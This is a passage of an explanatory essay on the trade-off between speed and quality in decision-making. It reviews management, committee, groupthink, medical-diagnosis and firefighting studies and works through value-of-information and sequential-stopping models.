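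Baum and Wally (2003) gathered data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that fast strategic decisions predicted later growth and profit. This is better evidence than data from a single point in time, because success in 2000 can't have caused fast decisions several years earlier. But market conditions could have caused both the fast decisions and the success. In Baum and Wally's model, the resources and opportunities in a market are related to how fast managers decide, and companies in rich markets tend to grow anyway.

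However, *Deciding Fast* (Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2005 study by Forbes in which new ventures that made strategic decisions quickly were less likely to survive. Shepherd and colleagues suspected that studies disagreed because researchers had looked at how fast markets change and neglected how forgiving they are. They studied one recent strategic decision at each of 117 British firms with 50 to 489 employees. Nearly half of the decisions concerned marketing, such as support for a new product, and the rest included acquisitions, new premises and reorganisations. At each firm, one senior manager rated how quickly the firm had decided and what its market was like, and a second rated how good the decision had been.

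Speed alone explained only about 1% more of the variation in decision quality, which could easily be chance. The relationship looked very different when Shepherd and colleagues considered both market features together.

| | Harsh market, with few opportunities | Rich market, with many opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable market | Faster decisions were worse (p = 0.03) | Faster decisions were better (p < 0.001) |
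| Stable market | No clear link (p = 0.39) | Faster decisions were perhaps slightly worse (p = 0.08) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed. Shepherd and colleagues attribute the result in the top row to what happens after a mistake. In a rich market, a company has the money to correct a bad choice, and competitors are busy with other opportunities. In a harsh market, the company may not be able to afford a second attempt, and competitors quickly copy whatever works. How easily a company can undo a decision therefore depends partly on its market.

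This could also explain why Eisenhardt's fast firms did so well. The microcomputer industry was unpredictable, but demand was growing quickly, which would put it in the top right of the table.

The table makes the result look firmer than it is. "Unpredictable" and "harsh" here mean at least about one standard deviation from the average. If the two features are unrelated and follow a bell curve, only about three of the 117 firms would fall in any given corner of the table. The results for the corners therefore depend heavily on straight lines fitted to firms nearer the middle. It is plausible even without these data that speed is more dangerous when mistakes would do a company serious harm, and the data add only modest support.

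### The speed trap

Studies like these usually attribute the need for speed to the market. Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) argued in *The speed trap* that a company's past emphasis on speed can also create that need. They based this on a 19-month study inside an internet start-up.

Perlow's *When You Say Yes But Mean No* (2003) appears to tell the story of the same company, Versity.com. Four University of Michigan undergraduates ran the company, which put free lecture notes online and hoped to earn money from advertising to students. According to the Harvard Gazette's *In business, silence is not golden* (2003), they raised $875,000 from early investors and family members, recruited note-takers at many universities and hired six more staff within a few months. Venture capital then led to the hiring of professional managers and a move to Silicon Valley. At one point the company was worth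 $125 million.

Two months after the new chief executive arrived, the founders and managers spent a nine-hour day at a hotel trying to agree on a direction. The founders wanted to keep serving students, while the new managers had started to think professors should be the main customers, but nobody raised the disagreement. At the end of the day, each of them said how the meeting had gone and added a balloon to a shared sculpture, and they all seemed pleased by how much they agreed.

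The next night one of the founders called the day a waste, and the other three nodded. Both groups went back to work on their own plans, though the company didn't have enough people or money for both. They kept quiet partly to protect their working relationships and partly because they thought there was no time for an argument.

Perlow describes a cycle in which people who feel they have to move fast hide their disagreements. The hidden disagreements then cause problems, such as two teams working towards different products, and these take time to fix. The company falls further behind, everyone feels more pressed, and people become less willing to start the next argument. Resentment adds to this, because someone who has kept quiet several times tends to trust their colleagues less and finds it harder to speak up.

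Skipping arguments to save time becomes a trap if each hour saved creates more than an hour of extra work later. Suppose a team saves ten hours this month this way, and every hour saved creates 1.2 hours of extra work the following month. If the team makes up that time by skipping more arguments, it has to save 12 hours next month, 14.4 the month after, and about 30 after six months. If each hour saved created only 0.8 hours of extra work, the amount would shrink to under three hours in the same period. The team can't easily tell in the first month which case it is in, because it gains ten hours either way.

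Versity bought a competitor, and then CollegeClub.com bought Versity and moved its operations to San Diego. CollegeClub filed for bankruptcy three months later, less than nine months after the hotel meeting. Deflem (1999), a critic of online lecture notes whose web page also covers the later events, reports that Student Advantage agreed to buy CollegeClub for about $18.25 million but left Versity out of the deal. By August 2000, according to a news report that Deflem reposted, nearly all of Versity's employees had left or lost their jobs.

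This is only one company, and it collapsed when many other internet companies were failing too. Perlow told the Harvard Gazette that silence was unlikely to be the only cause, and mentioned the end of the dotcom boom. Versity might have failed even if its managers had argued openly, and a company with the same habits might have survived in a better year. But Perlow was there as it happened and heard what people said both in meetings and in private, whereas a survey of managers would probably have recorded a team that agreed on its strategy and moved quickly.

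Versity also didn't make its most important decision quickly. Its managers hired, expanded and made deals very quickly, but never settled whether their customers were students or professors. By Eisenhardt's measure, they were still making that decision when the company ran out of money. Forefront's managers argued in front of one another until the chief executive chose, which took two months and left the company with a single plan.

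### Does speed cause the success?

Some firms may decide fast because they are already successful. Successful firms can pay for good data and experienced advisers, and a mistake is less likely to ruin them, so their managers have less reason to hesitate. Eisenhardt's fast firms were exactly the four whose sales had risen between 1983 and 1984. If speed and growth were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 70, so luck isn't a very good explanation. But a decision about a new product in 1984 can't have raised sales much that year, so at least some of the growth probably came before the decisions credited with it.

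Good management could also produce both speed and success. Suppose the quality of a firm's management has a correlation of 0.46 with both its decision speed and its performance. Speed and performance would then have a correlation of 0.46 × 0.46, or about 0.21, even if deciding faster did nothing to improve performance. That equals the entire average correlation in the meta-analysis. Nobody knows whether 0.46 is the right figure, but it isn't an extreme one.

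Comparing fast and slow decisions within the same firm would control for general management quality, but not for how hard the decisions are. Managers take longer over hard problems, and hard problems are more likely to go badly however long anyone spends on them. Similarly, short operations might have better results than long ones, but that wouldn't mean surgeons should operate faster.

The ratings also have problems. Eisenhardt used sales and profits, but also asked chief executives to score their own companies' effectiveness. Shepherd and colleagues were more careful and had one manager rate speed and another rate quality. But both managers knew how the decision had turned out, and people may remember a success as decisive and a failure as rushed or late. One of the three statements used to measure speed was that the team took "too long" compared with rivals. A manager may well agree with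 this because the decision went badly, however long it actually took.

Shepherd and colleagues tested statistically for this kind of problem and found no sign of it. The test has some value, but it needs something that affects speed and has no other connection with quality, which is hard to find. With only 117 firms, it could also easily miss a real problem. Shepherd and colleagues acknowledge that following firms over time would give better evidence of cause and effect.

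Failed companies tend to drop out of the data, as they did in the early studies of market pioneers. Suppose 40 out of 100 fast firms close, compared with 20 out of 100 careful ones, and the surviving fast firms earn an average of £150,000 a year, compared with £120,000 for the surviving careful ones. A researcher who surveyed only the survivors would find that fast firms earn 25% more. If we count the closed firms as earning nothing, the fast firms average £90,000 and the careful ones £96,000.

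Pooling 127 studies reduces the effect of chance, but it can't remove an error that most of them share. A correlation of 0.21 doesn't mean that a firm would perform better if it decided faster. Speed may still matter, since noisy ratings can also hide a real effect, and deciding fast may help some firms a great deal while harming others.

A proper test would randomly assign some teams to decide sooner and then follow all the teams, including those that fail. This might be possible for small decisions, since researchers have already randomised how founders learn to test ideas. It would be much harder to persuade companies to randomise the timing of a merger.

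### Getting speed and quality together

Good management may produce both speed and success, so it is more practical to ask what well-managed teams do. In *Fast and high-quality decision-making* (2023), Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues studied "behavioral integration", the extent to which top managers share information, work together and make decisions jointly. In the least integrated teams, each manager runs a department separately and has little to do with the others.

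Donald Hambrick, who came up with the concept, warned that all this talking could slow a team down. He described executives who had to sit through committee meetings twice a week to hear reports on activities unrelated to their own. Shepherd and colleagues argue that closely integrated teams rarely need such meetings, because their members talk informally nearly all the time.

They think this helps in two ways. When everyone has the same information, the process seems fairer, so people are less likely to withhold facts, form factions or try to undermine the result. People who talk constantly also come to use words the same way and understand each other more quickly, so they can combine what they each know without long explanations. Boyd made a similar argument about officers who had shared many experiences.

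Shepherd and colleagues give the example of an intensive care team treating a patient whose organs are failing. The team has very little time, but if the senior consultant dominates the discussion, a lung specialist who has noticed something important may never mention it. Asking the specialist takes a minute or two and could prevent hours of the wrong treatment.

They tested the theory on 117 strategic decisions, interviewed six top managers, and concluded that integration improves both speed and quality. They also argue that integration matters more when a decision is very uncertain, because uncertainty otherwise tends to make people share less and play more politics. One chief executive described the approach as getting everybody talking about the decision. Another said that the team did much of its thinking and challenging before it decided, much as Zap's managers did in their weekly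 meetings.

The sample is the same size as in the 2020 study and may be the same set of decisions, so it might not be separate evidence. A team may also get along better because its decisions keep working out. The explanation is still more convincing than the idea that managers gain speed by leaving people out. It fits what Eisenhardt saw in the fast computer firms, and it could explain how Versity's managers talked for nine hours without telling each other that they disagreed, which was what they most needed to know.

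## What deliberative practices cost and what they return

A one-hour meeting of ten people uses ten hours of work, and it delays the decision if somebody has to wait for it. Experiments can clearly show what people gain from some deliberative practices, because researchers can set problems with known answers and change only how people decide. Comparisons between companies can't show these gains clearly.

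### Five heads against one

Alan Blinder came away from his time as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve thinking that committees are slow to act. Blinder and Morgan tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2000) by having Princeton students play two games, alone and in groups of five.

In the first game, a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that was half red and half blue. Before one of the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the players had to say which. The score for a round was

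S = 40 + 60C − L

Here C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the number of draws the players waited after the change. Players who guessed before the change also lost a point for each draw they were early. A right answer therefore offset the penalty for 60 draws of waiting.

In the second game, the players set interest rates in a simulated economy for 20 quarters. They tried to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%, and lost a point from the quarter's score for every tenth of a percentage point they missed either target by. Early on, demand rose or fell permanently, but smaller random shocks made the change hard to spot.

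In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan (2008) repeated the interest-rate game with 252 Berkeley students in groups of four or eight. In *Committees Versus Individuals*, Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005) ran a similar game for the Bank of England with 170 students at the London School of Economics.

| Game | Score alone | Score in a group | Wait alone | Wait in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
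| Urn, Princeton | 83.7 | 86.8 | 6.4 draws | 6.6 draws |
| Interest rates, Princeton | 85.3 | 88.3 | 2.45 quarters | 2.30 quarters |
| Interest rates, Berkeley | 81.1 | 86.6 | about 3.3 quarters | about 3.3 quarters |
| Interest rates, London | 41 | 68 | not reported | not reported |

The groups did better every time, and at Princeton and Berkeley they waited for about as much data as individuals did. This surprised Blinder and Morgan, who didn't time anyone but were "quite certain" that the groups took longer by the clock. A few more hours in a meeting hardly matter to a central bank, which has to wait weeks for new figures anyway, but many other groups can't ignore the extra time.

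We can work out roughly when the extra labour is worthwhile. In the urn game, individuals chose the wrong colour 15.7% of the time and groups 10.7%. Suppose an hour of someone's time costs £50, and five people spend an hour on a decision that one of them could have made alone in the same time. The four extra hours cost £200 and reduce the chance of a mistake by five percentage points, so the meeting pays if a mistake would cost more than £4,000. If the group takes two hours, a mistake has to cost more than £9,000. Both thresholds are probably too low for people who know the task well, because the groups' advantage fell to 2.9 percentage points when Blinder and Morgan left out the first ten rounds of each kind of play.

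If five people are each right 84.3% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right about 97% of the time, but the real groups were right only 89.3% of the time. One likely reason is that everyone in a group watched the same balls come out of the urn, so if the first few happened to be misleading, they misled all five players.

At Berkeley, groups of eight scored only 1.3 points more than groups of four after Blinder and Morgan adjusted for the players' ability, and the difference could be due to chance. Groups led by their best solo player, who had a casting vote and double the reward, did no better than groups without a leader.

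Requiring unanimity made almost no difference to speed or scores at Princeton, because once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always gave in at once. At the computer maker Presidential, by contrast, managers argued for a year because each had a veto. The students had no departments to protect, so the experiment probably understates how long unanimity takes when people's interests conflict.

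Lombardelli and colleagues also tested whether discussion helped. In half of the committee rounds, members couldn't speak. Each entered an interest rate on a separate computer, which applied the median, and everyone then saw all five votes without names. The silent committees averaged 69 points and the talking ones 67, a difference that could easily be chance. Part of the committees' advantage came from the median, which limits the damage one or two very bad players can do. The rest seems to have come from seeing what the others chose.

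The London scores in the table overstate the committees' advantage, because the solo average includes early rounds when the students were still learning. The students averaged 51 in their last four solo rounds, so the fairer gap is about 17 points. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2002), in *Committees versus individuals*, also designed a version in which some students would only play alone, but the students were unwilling to play it. In another variant, they made discussion more important to the game, and the committees that talked did better, though only 15 students played it.

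If the question has a numerical answer, a group of five can therefore get much of the benefit of its size by collecting a separate answer from each member, which may take minutes. The London students all had the same figures, and talking is probably more useful when members know different things.

### Seven defects in 19 crises

Real crises have no known right answer, so researchers must find ways to score both the deliberation and the outcome. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) did this in *Decision Making during International Crises* for 19 crises that US presidents faced after the Second World War. They used historical accounts to count how many of seven defects the president's group showed in each one.

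Irving Janis and Leon Mann had drawn up the list of defects in 1977. A group with all seven considers too few options and overlooks some of its own aims. It ignores the risks of the option it prefers and never reconsiders the ones it rejected. It looks for too little information and gives too much weight to whatever supports its preference. It makes no proper plan for carrying out the decision or for what to do if it fails.

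Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected vital US interests and international conflict. Groups with more defects tended to have worse outcomes on both measures.

Avoiding the defects needn't take months. President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, and he announced a naval blockade six days later. In between, his advisers debated air strikes, an invasion and a blockade, and Janis thought highly of how they worked.

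The design can't show that the defects caused the bad outcomes. Historians who know that a crisis ended badly may look harder for blunders. Easy crises may also give advisers time to be thorough, and may turn out well whatever the advisers do. With only 19 cases, a correlation of 0.6 between defects and outcomes would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that the study relied on incomplete sources. Welch used newer evidence to re-examine the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 crises, and questioned the study's conclusions and criteria. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, which covers only that crisis.

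The study's findings could still hold even if Welch was right about Cuba, because changing the score of one crisis out of 19 wouldn't alter the overall pattern much. The other 18 are a more serious worry, since if the sources for the best documented crisis were incomplete, the sources for the rest are probably worse. Historians also still disagree about Cuba. *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis* disputes Janis's favourable view and argues that faulty premises guided Kennedy's advisers throughout.

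A later study, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002), found a similar pattern in different cases. It examined 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, with outcomes rated by 21 foreign policy experts. Outcomes were related to how the group was organised and how well it processed information, while the situation it faced mattered very little. This makes it less likely that good process just reflects easy problems, though the study still depends on written accounts by people who knew how the decisions had turned out.

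Careful groups also fail. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reanalysed several historical cases, including the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran. They found that policymakers deciding on the rescue had shown many more signs of vigilance than of groupthink, Janis's term for group members unwittingly conforming to a consensus.

*Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) uses the original 19 crises to identify five causes of the defects: the group has no tradition of impartial leadership, it has no tradition of methodical procedure, it overestimates itself, it is closed-minded, and its members feel pressure to agree. Closed-mindedness may be hard to cure, but a leader can easily wait until everyone else has spoken before giving an opinion.

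### Scoring the parts before the whole

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony's mediating assessments protocol makes several of these defects less likely. Suppose a board is deciding whether to buy a competitor. It would proceed as follows:

1. Before anyone studies the deal, the board lists the questions that the decision depends on, such as the competitor's likely revenue, the quality of its managers and the risk that regulators will block the purchase.
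2. Different people study each question as independently as they can.
3. Where possible, they answer by comparing the company with similar ones. "Better managed than 70% of the companies we have looked at" is more useful than "well managed".
4. At the meeting, the board takes one question at a time. Each member writes down a rating, everyone looks at the spread and discusses it, and then they all rate again.
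5. The members discuss the purchase as a whole only after they have rated every part, with all the ratings in front of them.

If the board spends ten minutes on each of seven questions, the rating takes 70 minutes, probably not much longer than an ordinary argument about an acquisition. Most of the extra work is preparation. A venture capital firm, which makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, has to write its list of questions only once.

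The best evidence for scoring the parts first comes from hiring. In a 2022 reanalysis of earlier research, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that ratings from structured interviews correlate at about 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. If ratings and performance follow bell curves, an employer choosing between two candidates would pick the better one 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% of the time with an unstructured one. A structured interview needn't take longer, though someone has to prepare the questions.

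But employers interview for similar jobs repeatedly, so they can learn which questions predict performance. A board buying its first competitor has no such history and may choose the wrong seven questions. Kahneman and colleagues also reported no trial comparing the whole protocol with an ordinary board discussion.

Part of such a trial could be done in weeks. A large investment firm could give the same proposals to two committees that use the protocol and two that don't, and see which pair disagrees less. This would show whether the protocol reduces noise, but not whether the committees were right, since two committees can agree on a bad investment.

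In a 2010 McKinsey Quarterly article, Lovallo and Sibony also reported a survey of 1,048 business decisions. They concluded that the quality of the decision process mattered six times as much as the quantity and detail of the analysis. Companies in the top quarter for process had a return on investment 6.9 percentage points higher than those in the bottom quarter.

The survey is much weaker evidence than its size suggests. The managers reported on both the process and the result, so hindsight may have biased their answers. The consultancy that published the survey also sells advice on making decisions.

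The comparison with analysis is misleading too. If nearly every company builds the same kind of financial model before a big investment, differences in modelling can't explain much of the difference in results, even if the model is essential. The survey is therefore a poor reason to cut analysis, but it fits the idea that a company can analyse a decision thoroughly and then waste that work in a bad meeting.

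### Deciding late at Toyota

Deliberation can also save time later. In *The Second Toyota Paradox* (1995), Allen Ward, Jeffrey Liker and colleagues reported that Toyota considered more designs than other carmakers and delayed some decisions longer, yet may have developed cars faster than any of them.

A typical carmaker chose one design early and passed it from department to department. If the body engineers changed it to suit the factory, they could cause problems for the suspension engineers, who then asked for another change. At Toyota, each department worked out a range of designs it could accept. The departments looked for designs that suited all of them and dropped the weaker ones as test results came in.

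Someone who proposes a single meeting time to ten people may have to propose several more. Asking everyone for all the times they are free is slower at first, but it usually produces a time in one round.

To see when waiting pays, suppose an engineering team can choose a design in week 2 or test three designs and choose in week 6. Either way, 20 weeks of work follow the choice, and if the design turns out to be wrong, the team has to redo 12 of them. An early choice has a 50% chance of being wrong and a late choice a 5% chance. The expected length of the project is then

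- choosing early: 2 + 20 + 0.50 × 12 = 28 weeks
- choosing late: 6 + 20 + 0.05 × 12 = 26.6 weeks

The four-week wait shortens the project if it lowers the chance of a wrong choice by more than 4/12, or 33 percentage points. In a simple project with little to redo, the wait adds four weeks. The team also pays for work on two designs that it will throw away.

Ward and colleagues based their account on interviews at carmakers and suppliers, and nobody has rerun a Toyota project with early decisions for comparison. Toyota also differed from its rivals in many other ways, such as its long relationships with suppliers, so we can't tell how much time its late decisions saved. It is plausible that they saved time, because the engineers were testing and rejecting designs while they waited.

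### Telling doctors to slow down

Many writers on medical error have blamed it on doctors jumping to conclusions, which suggests that doctors should slow down. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Geoffrey Norman and colleagues tested this advice on doctors in their second year of specialist training at three Canadian medical schools. They told 96 doctors to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. Each doctor then diagnosed 20 written cases on a computer.

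The careful doctors took 89 seconds per case and the quick ones 69. The careful ones were right 45.0% of the time and the quick ones 44.5%, so spending 29% more time barely improved their accuracy.

Doctors in both groups spent an average of 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong. This doesn't mean that the extra time caused the errors, since a doctor who recognises a disease can answer at once, while one who doesn't may search for a while and still get it wrong.

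The trial has weaknesses. Norman and colleagues tested the quick group in 2010 and the careful group in 2011 instead of assigning doctors at random, though there is no obvious reason why one year's doctors should be better. Twenty seconds is also little extra time. Most importantly, the written case already contained all the information the doctors would get. On a ward, a doctor who slows down might examine the patient again or order a blood test. The trial is quite convincing, but only about the effect of thinking harder about the same facts.

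Sílvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and their colleagues gave doctors a procedure called structured reflection. The doctor writes down a first diagnosis, then the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that should be present if it were right but are missing. The doctor then lists alternative diagnoses, checks each in the same way, and ranks them.

In a 2008 experiment with 42 hospital trainees, a structured procedure for reflecting on a diagnosis improved accuracy in complex cases but made no difference in simple ones. In another experiment, published in 2010, trainees who had recently seen a disease were more likely to diagnose it in patients who had a different disease with similar symptoms. The procedure helped them correct these mistakes.

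General warnings about bias seem less useful. In a trial published in 2014, Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students about common biases in diagnosis and how to guard against them, but the training didn't reduce the students' errors. A student who knows that people tend to stop searching too soon still has to work out what else to look for in this patient. Structured reflection at least makes the doctor look for a missing symptom. But it can't help someone who has never heard of the right disease, and it wastes time on a case the doctor would have got right in ten seconds.

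These experiments are small, and most used trainees and written cases. A hospital that made doctors fill in the full table for every patient would probably lose more from longer queues than it gained in accuracy. It would do better to reserve the procedure for complicated cases and patients who aren't responding to treatment.

### Fire commanders who rarely compare options

In the 1980s, Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced American fire crew commanders about difficult incidents. Klein had expected them to compare at least two options. They said they hardly ever did, and in about 80% of 156 decisions they had recognised the type of situation and taken the first workable action that came to mind.

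Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, calls this recognition-primed decision. The commander recognises a familiar pattern from cues such as the colour of the smoke, and so knows what to expect, what to aim for and which action usually works. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action, fixes any problem that comes up, and moves on to another action only if the problem can't be fixed.

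In one of Klein's cases, a crew had to rescue a semi-conscious woman lying across the supports of a road sign below a bridge. The commander imagined trying to fasten a rescue harness to her and saw that moving her would be too dangerous. He rejected a strap for the same reason. He then imagined using a ladder belt, couldn't see anything wrong with it, and gave the order. The belt turned out to be too big, and the woman slipped out as the crew lifted her, but firefighters below caught her.

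Comparing all three options in a table might not have prevented this, because nobody had thought about her size. Someone else might have noticed the problem if asked what could go wrong, and asking takes a few seconds at a fire.

Klein's interviews are good evidence of how commanders remember deciding, but weaker evidence that they decided well. The commanders described incidents from memory and may have forgotten options they considered briefly. The study also had no comparison group of commanders who weighed several options at the same kind of fire.

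Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, agreed with Klein in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition deserves trust if the situation contains reliable cues and the person has had enough practice with prompt feedback. A fire commander can see within minutes whether the water is working, but an investor in new companies may wait eight years to learn whether an investment was good, and by then it is hard to say which cue should have predicted the outcome.

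This could explain why Eisenhardt's fast managers compared several options while Klein's commanders didn't. The managers rarely made the same strategic decision twice, so they had few patterns to recognise. They also had weeks to decide, so comparing options did much less harm than it would have in a burning building.

### What extra time has to add

The doctors who slowed down had the same facts and knowledge as before, so they mostly reached the same answers. Extra time is more likely to improve a decision if people use it to get new information, such as a test result or the opinion of someone who hasn't heard theirs.

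Suppose a researcher choosing between two projects picks the better one 60% of the time. If another week of thinking changes her mind in 10% of cases, and she is as likely to switch to the worse project as to the better one, her chance of being right is still 60% and she has lost a week.

Alternatively, she could ask four colleagues to read both plans, and all five could write down their choices before talking. If each is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 68% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because colleagues often make the same mistakes. But if the wrong project would waste 20 weeks, the full eight-point gain would save 1.6 weeks on average, while the reading might take each colleague an hour.

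She could also follow the vote with a two-week pilot that exposes a wrong choice 70% of the time and never rejects a right one. The vote leaves a 32% chance that the group has picked the wrong project, so the pilot would save about 4.5 weeks on average for the two weeks it takes. If the wrong project would waste only five weeks, the pilot would save about 1.1 weeks and wouldn't be worth running. The vote would still save 0.4 of a week, or about two working days, for a few hours of reading.

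## When to stop deliberating

A group that has taken a vote and run a pilot could always do more before it chooses, such as run another pilot or ask an outside expert. To avoid analysis paralysis, it should continue only while it expects the benefits of deliberating further to outweigh the downsides, so it needs a way to estimate those benefits.

### The value of another week

The value of information is the expected improvement in a choice from learning something before making it. Let A and B be the expected values of two options now, and A′ and B′ their expected values once the information has arrived. Then

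value of information = E[max(A′, B′)] − max(A, B)

where E averages over everything the group might learn. The result can't be negative, because the group is free to ignore what it learns. It is zero if nothing the group could learn would change its choice. The group should keep going if this value exceeds the cost of getting the information, including the cost of the delay.

A hypothetical research group has to choose between two projects. It knows that one is worth 100 and the other 60, but not which is which. If its chance of picking the better project is p, it gets 60 + 40p on average, or 80 if it picks at random. The table shows how four weeks of study might change this average, and what is left after subtracting the loss from delay.

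| Weeks of study | Chance of picking the better project | Expected value | Added by the latest week | Left if a week costs 1 | Left if a week costs 3 | Left if a week costs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80 | | **80** | 80 | **80** |
| 1 | 65% | 86 | 6 | 85 | 83 | 79 |
| 2 | 75% | 90 | 4 | 88 | **84** | 76 |
| 3 | 81% | 92.4 | 2.4 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 71.4 |
| 4 | 85% | 94 | 1.6 | **90** | 82 | 66 |

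If each week of delay subtracts 3, the group should stop after two weeks, because the second week adds 4 but the third adds only 2.4. If each week subtracts 7, the group should choose at once, because even the first week adds less than that. If each week subtracts 1, the group should use all four weeks and then ask what a fifth would add.

The group that chooses at once will pick the worse project half the time, but it can't do better when a week of delay loses 7. Someone who looked only at the result might still call the choice reckless. Even a perfect answer would raise the expected value only from 80 to 100, so no amount of study could be worth more than 20.

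A group that looks only one week ahead may stop deliberating too early if the benefits arrive all at once. A pilot might take three weeks, show nothing until it ends, and then raise the expected value by 12. If each week of delay lowers the expected value by 3, the total loss is 9, so the pilot is worth running even though the first week adds nothing by itself. The group therefore has to compare gains and losses over a period long enough to produce a result.

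In *Sequential Evidence Accumulation*, Strzalecki (2023) divides the information people gain by delaying into signals from outside and what they find through memory and introspection. The doctors who slowed down over written cases could gain only the second kind.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The group can usually do better by deciding when to stop based on what it has found, rather than fixing the length of the study beforehand as in the table. The 75% after two weeks is an average. Perhaps half the time the first two weeks' results agree and the group is 90% sure, and the other half they conflict and it is only 60% sure.

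When the results agree, a third, independent study that is right 72% of the time can't change the group's mind, so it adds nothing. When they conflict, the group should follow the new study, which raises its chance of being right from 60% to 72% and adds 4.8. If a week of delay subtracts 3, the group should stop when the results agree and continue when they conflict. This leaves it with 84.9 on average, compared with 84 if it always stops after two weeks.

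The statistician Abraham Wald developed the general version of this method, the sequential test, in the 1940s. Imagine an urn that is either 70% red or 70% blue, with equal probability. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each one back, and can guess the main colour whenever they like. For each ball, they add

log(probability of this ball if the urn is mostly red ÷ probability if it is mostly blue)

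to a running total, and they stop when the total reaches +k or −k. Here every red ball adds log(7/3) and every blue ball subtracts the same amount, so all that matters is how far one colour is ahead.

| Lead needed to stop | Chance of being right | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 84% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 93% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 97% | 9.3 |
| 5 | 99% | 12.1 |

The best lead depends on what a draw costs. If a wrong guess costs £1,000 and each draw costs £20, the player should wait for a lead of three, which gives an expected total cost of about £201. If each draw costs £5, a lead of five is best, and if each costs £100, the player should draw one ball and guess.

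Using the evidence to decide when to stop saves a lot of time. A player who waits for a lead of three needs only about six draws on average, while one who fixes the number in advance needs 13 to be at least as accurate. The first player can stop after three draws if they all match, and keeps drawing only when the results are mixed.

Psychologists use a continuous version of Wald's test, the drift-diffusion model, to describe how people make quick choices. Evidence x starts at zero and changes by

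dx = A dt + c dW

in each brief moment dt. A is the drift, the average rate at which evidence builds up for the right answer, and c dW is random noise. The person chooses as soon as x reaches a threshold, +z for the right answer or −z for the wrong one. The error rate and the average decision time are then

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

If A and c are both 1, a threshold of 1 gives an error rate of 12% and a decision time of 0.76 units. Doubling the threshold cuts the error rate to 2% but raises the decision time to 1.93 units, about two and a half times as long. According to Holmes and Cohen (2014), no other procedure reaches a given average accuracy faster, provided the quality of the evidence stays constant.

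### A long struggle as a sign of a near-tie

In the urn game, the threshold should stay the same however long the game lasts. If the player has drawn ten red balls and ten blue ones, the urn is still equally likely to be either kind. The player knows that one colour makes up 70% of the urn, so the tie must be bad luck, and drawing another ball is as worthwhile as it was at the start.

In most choices, though, people don't know how much better one option is than another. A hiring committee that still can't choose between two candidates after three rounds of interviews will probably conclude that they are about equally good, in which case it hardly matters which one it hires.

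*Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) models a person choosing between two options. The person starts with a rough idea of how good each option is, receives a stream of noisy evidence about both, and incurs a constant cost c per unit of time. The best policy is to stop once the difference between the options' expected values exceeds a threshold, which falls steadily towards zero as time passes.

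There are two reasons for the fall. The more evidence people already have, the less a new piece changes their view. And if they are still undecided after a long time, the options are probably close, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

In terms of raw evidence, the threshold after a long time t is approximately

1 / (2c(1/σ₀² + t/α²))

where σ₀² is the variance of the person's initial beliefs about each option and α measures how noisy the evidence is. Doubling the cost of time halves this threshold. Once t is large, doubling the time already spent roughly halves it too.

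The stakes can shrink quickly, as a variation on the two-project example shows. Here the group doesn't know the difference between the projects. It thinks the difference follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20, and each week's study measures it with an error that also has a standard deviation of 20. The table assumes that every study so far has found the projects exactly level.

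| Weeks of study, all level | Standard deviation of the remaining difference | Value of learning the true difference | Value of another week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 14 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

If a week costs 3, the group should stop studying after two weeks, even if it is still completely undecided and has to toss a coin. People often find this hard to accept, because being undecided feels like a reason to keep studying. It would be a good reason if the group knew that one project was worth 40 more than the other but not which one, because a coin toss would then lose 20 on average, however long the group had been undecided.

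Starting beliefs also matter. Fudenberg and colleagues expect someone to spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the difference in value turns out to be the same for both pairs. This is because houses vary more, and the person couldn't have known beforehand that these two were close.

A tie can also mean that the study is uninformative. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss an older model in which the person knows how much the options differ but not how well the evidence can tell them apart. The threshold falls in this model too, because a long stalemate suggests that more of the same evidence won't help, but it falls more slowly. Here the group should abandon the study without concluding that the options are equal. Two medical treatments might look equally good after a year because the trial measured the wrong symptom, even though one saves far more lives. A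 coin toss would then be a poor way to choose if a better trial were possible.

### Why good chess players' fast moves are better

If people stop early when the evidence is clear, their quick decisions should tend to be their best ones. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter tested this in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), using 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional chess games played between 2014 and 2017. Every player was rated at least 2,500, the level required of a grandmaster, and had at least two hours of thinking time per game. The researchers left out each player's first 15 moves because players often memorise these.

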